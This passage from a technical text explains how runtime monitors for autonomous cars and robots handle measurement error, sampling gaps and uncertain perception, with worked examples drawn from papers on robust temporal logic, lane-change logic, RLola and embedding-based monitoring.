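Nobody can replay a real drive from the moment of the alarm to see what would have happened without a correction. Developers can let the monitor record its warnings without acting on them while a safety driver supervises the car. But in the most dangerous cases the safety driver will brake, and then it is unknown whether the car would have committed the predicted violation.

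## Measurement error and sampling: verdicts that can be wrong

Measurement errors can make even a conclusive verdict wrong, because the first section's proof that such verdicts are permanent relies on correct observations.

Suppose a car must always keep a gap of at least 20 m, and its sensor can be off by up to 0.5 m. If the reading is 19.6 m, the true gap is between 19.1 and 20.1 m. A monitor that treats the reading as exact returns "violating" and keeps that verdict for the rest of the drive, although the car may have kept the required gap throughout. A monitor that considers every gap consistent with the reading returns "inconclusive".

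### Allowing for every possible true value

The definitions from the first section need a small change. Let $C(u)$ be the set of true prefixes that could have produced the readings $u$. The readings are satisfying if every prefix in $C(u)$ is satisfying, violating if every prefix in $C(u)$ is violating, and inconclusive otherwise. Verdicts are then permanent again as long as the error bound is correct, because further readings can rule out possible true prefixes but never add new ones.

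A verdict can now be inconclusive because later behaviour could still satisfy or violate the rule, or because the readings are too imprecise. In the second case, waiting may not help. If the rule applies for only 10 seconds and the lowest reading in that time was 19.6 m, the verdict can remain inconclusive after the 10 seconds have passed.

In *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022) call a monitor *sound* if its conclusive verdicts hold for every true signal compatible with the readings. An *exact* monitor is sound, always returns a verdict, and returns "inconclusive" only when the readings are compatible with both satisfaction and violation.

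This caution costs time. The table shows three monitors for the 20 m rule, with the gap shrinking by 2 m per second.

| The monitor reports a violation if the reading is | True gaps at which a false report is possible | Longest delay after a real violation begins |
|---|---|---|
| below 20.5 m | 20 to 21 m | none |
| below 20 m | 20 to 20.5 m | 0.25 s |
| below 19.5 m | none | 0.5 s |

The monitor in the last row reports a violation only when the violation is certain. If the sensor reads 0.5 m too high, the true gap has shrunk to 19 m by the time the reading falls to 19.5 m. This monitor is suitable for proving an offence, while the one in the first row is better for giving a warning.

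The middle row shows the plain monitor, whose verdicts can be wrong or late. Tolerances are safe only if the monitor can also return the third verdict, inconclusive. The misclassified run in Hakemann's thesis passed because his monitor counted a possible violation as compliance.

### What happens between two samples

A monitor can miss a violation even when its readings are perfect. Suppose it samples once a second and reads a gap of 20.3 m while the gap is closing at 2 m/s. The car then brakes, reducing the closing speed by 4 m/s every second. After half a second the gap is 19.8 m, and after a full second it is back to 20.3 m. The gap was below 20 m for about 0.6 seconds, but neither reading shows it. If the rule applied only to that second, the monitor would wrongly return "satisfying". For an "eventually" requirement, a monitor can make the opposite error, missing a brief success and reporting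 a violation when the deadline passes.

A limit on acceleration also limits how much a monitor can miss. If the closing speed changes by at most $a$ per second and the samples are $\Delta$ seconds apart, the gap can fall at most

$$\frac{a\,\Delta^2}{8}$$

below the straight line between two readings. With $a$ = 10 m/s², this is 1.25 m for one sample per second, but only about 1 cm for ten. At that rate, the sensor's error of 0.5 m matters far more than the time between samples. There is no such limit for a yes-or-no signal, such as a status bit that flips for 30 milliseconds.

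Lost samples leave longer gaps between measurements. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez treat imprecise and missing inputs as unknowns in a formula that the monitor solves step by step as observations arrive. Finkbeiner and colleagues make up for missing samples with a model of how the system moves. In their example, a quantity $y$ must be at least 0.2 at five successive steps, but the sensor measures it only at the first and last. Each reading is 0.1, with an error of up to 1, so the monitor cannot tell from the readings alone whether the requirement was met. With the model added, a solver proves that the system broke the requirement. One solver took 9.4 milliseconds to do this, and another took about 300.

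However, this result follows from the model alone. Over four steps, the model turns $y$ into roughly its own negative, so $y$ cannot be at least 0.2 at both ends. The example shows that a model can replace missing samples, but not that it makes imprecise readings more useful.

### Lanes and reserved space

*Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information* (Ody, 2017) deals with errors in both position and time on a motorway. It uses Multi-Lane Spatial Logic (MLSL), which describes traffic by the space each car takes up. Lanes are numbered, and position along a lane is a real number. Each car has a *reservation*, which covers the car and its braking distance. To change lanes, a car first sets a *claim* on the new lane, like switching on an indicator, and then turns the claim into a reservation. It has reservations in both lanes during the change and gives up the old one afterwards.

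A formula describes the view, a part of the road that moves along with one of the cars. A basic statement is true when a stretch of lane is free, or when a certain car has reserved or claimed it. Operators combine these statements to describe stretches that follow one another in a lane or lie side by side in neighbouring lanes. The central safety requirement is that no two cars' reservations ever overlap.

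The recording consists of a starting situation and a list of timestamped events, such as a new reservation or a change in acceleration. Each car's acceleration is constant between events, so a formula gives its position at every instant. The method therefore has no sampling gaps, as long as the recorded accelerations are correct.

### A lane change that is only just safe

In Ody's main example, car D is moving from lane 2 to lane 3, and car E, behind it, is moving from lane 1 to lane 2. D gives up lane 2 at 1.0 seconds and E reserves it at 1.1 seconds, so in the recording the two cars never hold it at the same time. At 1.0 seconds, the rear of D is at 34 m, and the space E is about to reserve extends from 18 to 33 m.

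Ody then allows timestamps to be wrong by up to 0.1 seconds and positions by up to 1 m.

| Errors allowed | Can the reservations of D and E overlap? |
|---|---|
| none | No, because D leaves lane 2 before E reserves it. |
| time only | No. Both may hold lane 2 for 0.1 s, but their reservations are at least 1 m apart. |
| position only | No, because they still never hold lane 2 at the same time. |
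| both | Yes, by up to 1 m. |

The requirement holds for the recording, but not *robustly*. To hold robustly, it must hold at every instant of every run that differs from the recording by no more than the allowed errors. Within these limits, events of different cars may occur in a different order, as they do here. The same errors would also let D's reservation overlap with that of car C, which is further ahead in lane 2. Ody does not mention this overlap.

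To check robust satisfaction, a program writes one large formula about real numbers:

1. It describes the starting positions, speeds and lanes.
2. It lets each reservation and claim event happen at any time within 0.1 seconds of its timestamp.
3. It chooses an arbitrary moment, moves all cars to where they would be then, and ignores everything later.
4. It shifts each car's position, and the end of its reservation, by up to 1 m.
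5. It asks whether the requirement can fail at that moment.

An algorithm can always answer this question, because the formula uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. A solution describes a concrete way the run could have been unsafe, and if there is none, the requirement holds robustly. For some requirements, including this one, the formula has a simpler form that standard solvers can handle much faster.

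### What the method leaves out

A negative answer in this check means that at least one compatible run is unsafe. It is not a violating verdict, which would require every compatible run to be unsafe. Ody doesn't define a check for this stronger condition, so the method can confirm safety despite errors but cannot confirm a violation.

Ody's check works only on finished recordings, and only for requirements that some condition about the road always holds. It assumes that lane data and the times of acceleration changes are exact, because an error in when a car began to brake would affect every later position. Ody does not prove the correctness claims and reports no experiments, so we don't know how long the check would take for real traffic.

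The result also depends on the length of the reservations. Ody calculates the braking distance as $v^2/b$, although a car that brakes steadily at $b$ needs only half of that. With the actual braking distance, E's reservation would end at 27 m instead of 33 m, and D and E would remain apart despite the errors. Doubling the distance provides a margin, but a monitor with generous margins for both braking and error will class many ordinary manoeuvres as possibly unsafe.

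### Errors that stay the same

Ody's position errors can take any value within the limit at each moment, but real sensors are more regular. Finkbeiner and colleagues divide the error into an unknown offset $o$, which stays the same for the whole run, and noise $e_t$, which is new at each reading:

$$\text{reading}_t=\text{true value}_t+o+e_t$$

Suppose a truck in a platoon must keep a gap of 20 to 25 m, and its sensor has a fixed offset of up to 0.4 m in either direction and noise of up to 0.1 m. It reads 25.4 m and, some time later, 19.7 m. Each reading is inconclusive by itself, since the true gap could have been 25 m the first time and 20 m the second. But the first gap was permitted only if the offset makes the sensor read at least 0.3 m too high, and the second only if it makes the sensor read at least 0.2 m too low. Since a fixed offset can't be in both directions, at least one of the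 gaps broke the rule, and the monitor can return "violating" even though it can't determine which one did.

The 2022 algorithm writes the readings, the error limits and the requirement as one set of constraints. A solver checks whether the constraints have a solution when the requirement holds, and then whether they have one when it fails. If only one version has a solution, the verdict is conclusive. The researchers prove that this monitor is exact and that the problem is NP-complete, so the computing time may grow exponentially in the worst case. The monitor evaluates each time window only after it has closed, so like the delayed monitors for cruise control, it is not designed to give the earliest possible verdict.

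(The paper's own example has a misprint. Its readings of 5.7 and 2.6 are supposed to contradict each other, but an offset of 0.3 explains both. A second reading of 1.6 would make the argument work.)

A fixed measurement offset helps a monitor prove a violation of "always keep the gap between 20 and 25 m", but not compliance. A single moment outside that range breaks the rule, and the error at that moment can be just as large whether it is fixed or varies.

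### Calculating with uncertain readings

Monitors often calculate new quantities from their readings, and the errors carry over. Suppose a monitor estimates closing speed from two gap readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, each off by up to 0.5 m. Simple interval arithmetic gives an error of up to 1 m in the difference, or 10 m/s in the speed. This bound is too loose, because part of each reading's error is an offset that is the same in both readings and cancels out. Only the noise of up to 0.1 m per reading remains, so the speed is off by at most 2 m/s.

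The monitoring language RLola represents each source of measurement error with its own symbol, called a *slack variable*, which stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1 (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026, *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*). If two readings share an offset, its symbol cancels out when the monitor subtracts one reading from the other.

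Every reading adds a new symbol for its noise, so the monitor must track more and more symbols for a quantity such as total distance travelled. For some requirements, it can merge symbols without losing precision. For example, $5\epsilon_1+5\epsilon_2$ covers the same range as $10\epsilon$ if $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ occur nowhere else. The researchers identify a class of specifications for which this always works and the monitor needs only a fixed amount of memory.

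For other specifications, the monitor has to approximate. In *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) limit the number of symbols and replace the exact set of possible values with a slightly larger one. They tested this on simulated runs of a robot that has to stay within a working area. The monitor's false-positive rate was between 2.5% and 6.6%, depending on how it enlarged the set, and each update took less than 0.1 milliseconds.

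### When "inconclusive" is not an option

A system that must act immediately may need a yes-or-no verdict. RLola therefore lets the engineer choose what share $p$ of the possible range must lie beyond the limit before the monitor reports a violation. With a reading of 19.6 m, the gap is between 19.1 and 20.1 m, and 90% of that range is below 20 m. The monitor reports a violation if $p$ is 65% but not if it is 95%.

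The share is not a probability, because the true gap may be more likely to lie in some parts of the range than in others. The choice of $p$ also moves the monitor between the rows of the first table. With $p$ = 0, it reports every possible violation, and with $p$ = 100%, it reports only those that are certain. At 50%, it reports a violation whenever the middle of the range is beyond the limit. For a single reading, the middle is the reading itself, so the monitor gives the same verdicts as one that ignores measurement error.

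### What exactness costs

RLola's online monitor checks at each step whether some possible error makes that step acceptable, but not whether a single offset makes all steps acceptable. It would therefore miss the truck's violation. To detect it, the monitor would have to store all earlier equations and solve them together. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues argue in *Stream-based Monitoring under Measurement Noise* that constant memory is more important during operation than correcting earlier verdicts.

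The offline version solves all steps together, so it finds violations that the online monitor misses, but it is slow. The researchers tried both versions on about 5,500 recorded events from a car's emissions test, in which the monitor has to decide whether the drive meets the legal conditions for a valid test. The offline solver did not finish within an hour, so they measured its running time on a 200-event section. A newer online monitor processed the whole drive in about 0.11 seconds.

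In the same recording, the car often drove at close to 140 km/h. A test drive is valid only if it exceeds 145 km/h for at most 3% of its motorway time. A 4% error could make 140 km/h read as 145.6 km/h, and with some combinations of noise the monitor could no longer confirm that the drive was valid.

### Perception without an error bound

All these methods need a limit on the measurement error. In *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, Finkbeiner and colleagues take this limit from the sensor's data sheet, which they treat as a contract with the manufacturer. One reviewer asked in the paper's published reviews whether the method is still sound if the numbers are guesses. By the paper's own reasoning it is not, because all its conclusions depend on the sensor's error staying within the stated limit.

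No such contract exists for a neural network that interprets camera images. It may place a pedestrian half a metre too far away, miss her altogether, or mistake a neighbouring lane's light for the car's own, as the detector in the traffic-light study did. An error range wide enough to cover these cases would leave nearly every verdict inconclusive. Finkbeiner and colleagues suggest allowing for a fixed number of arbitrarily wrong readings, which would help with an isolated false detection but not with a pedestrian whom the network misses for several seconds. Another option is a statistical bound, like those on forecasts in the previous section.

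Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), the embedding-based method from the section on cruise control, does without estimated positions and distances. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the statement "this situation is present" counts as true if

$$\min_{g}\,d(z_t,z_g)\le\epsilon,$$

where $z_t$ is the embedding of the current image (the list of numbers that a neural network makes from it), the $z_g$ are those of the reference images, $d$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold.

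One method sets the threshold at the value that best balances missed and false detections on labelled recordings. The other uses conformal prediction to limit missed detections. In the test with a simple simulated car, the monitor detected 93% of real events with the second method, up from 83% with the first, but the share of its detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%.

### What driving would require

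The other tests in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* use robot arms. In simulation, the arms stacked blocks, sorted them by colour, and picked up and placed objects. On a combined score for missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect, ETL averaged 0.82, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for two other methods that use embeddings. On the sorting task it scored only 0.59. On recordings of real robot arms it scored 0.81. It identified the correct order of steps in four of five recordings and failed on the other, where the network represented different steps similarly.

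These results support using ETL to track task stages that look clearly different. They are weak evidence for driving, because many traffic rules depend on small differences between similar images. A 19 m gap looks almost the same as a 21 m gap, while the same gap looks very different at night or in rain. A test for driving would have to show that the embeddings separate lawful from unlawful situations more strongly than they separate day from night. It would need road recordings with independent ground-truth measurements, for example from lidar, and enough rare events to estimate how many the monitor misses.

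If a camera takes 30 images a second and the monitor wrongly detects a forbidden situation in one image out of 1,000, it produces 108 false detections an hour. For a rule such as "never enter this area", the first false detection is enough for a permanent violating verdict, so the error rate would have to be far lower than one in 1,000.

ETL has no "inconclusive" verdict to return when such errors are possible. Its monitor returns only positive or negative, and for "eventually reach the goal" it returns negative at every step until the goal appears. A natural extension would be to set two thresholds on an image's distance from the references. An image below the lower threshold would count as a detection, one above the upper threshold as no detection, and one in between as undecided. Without a known error bound, however, even a verdict outside the undecided range would be only statistically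 reliable.
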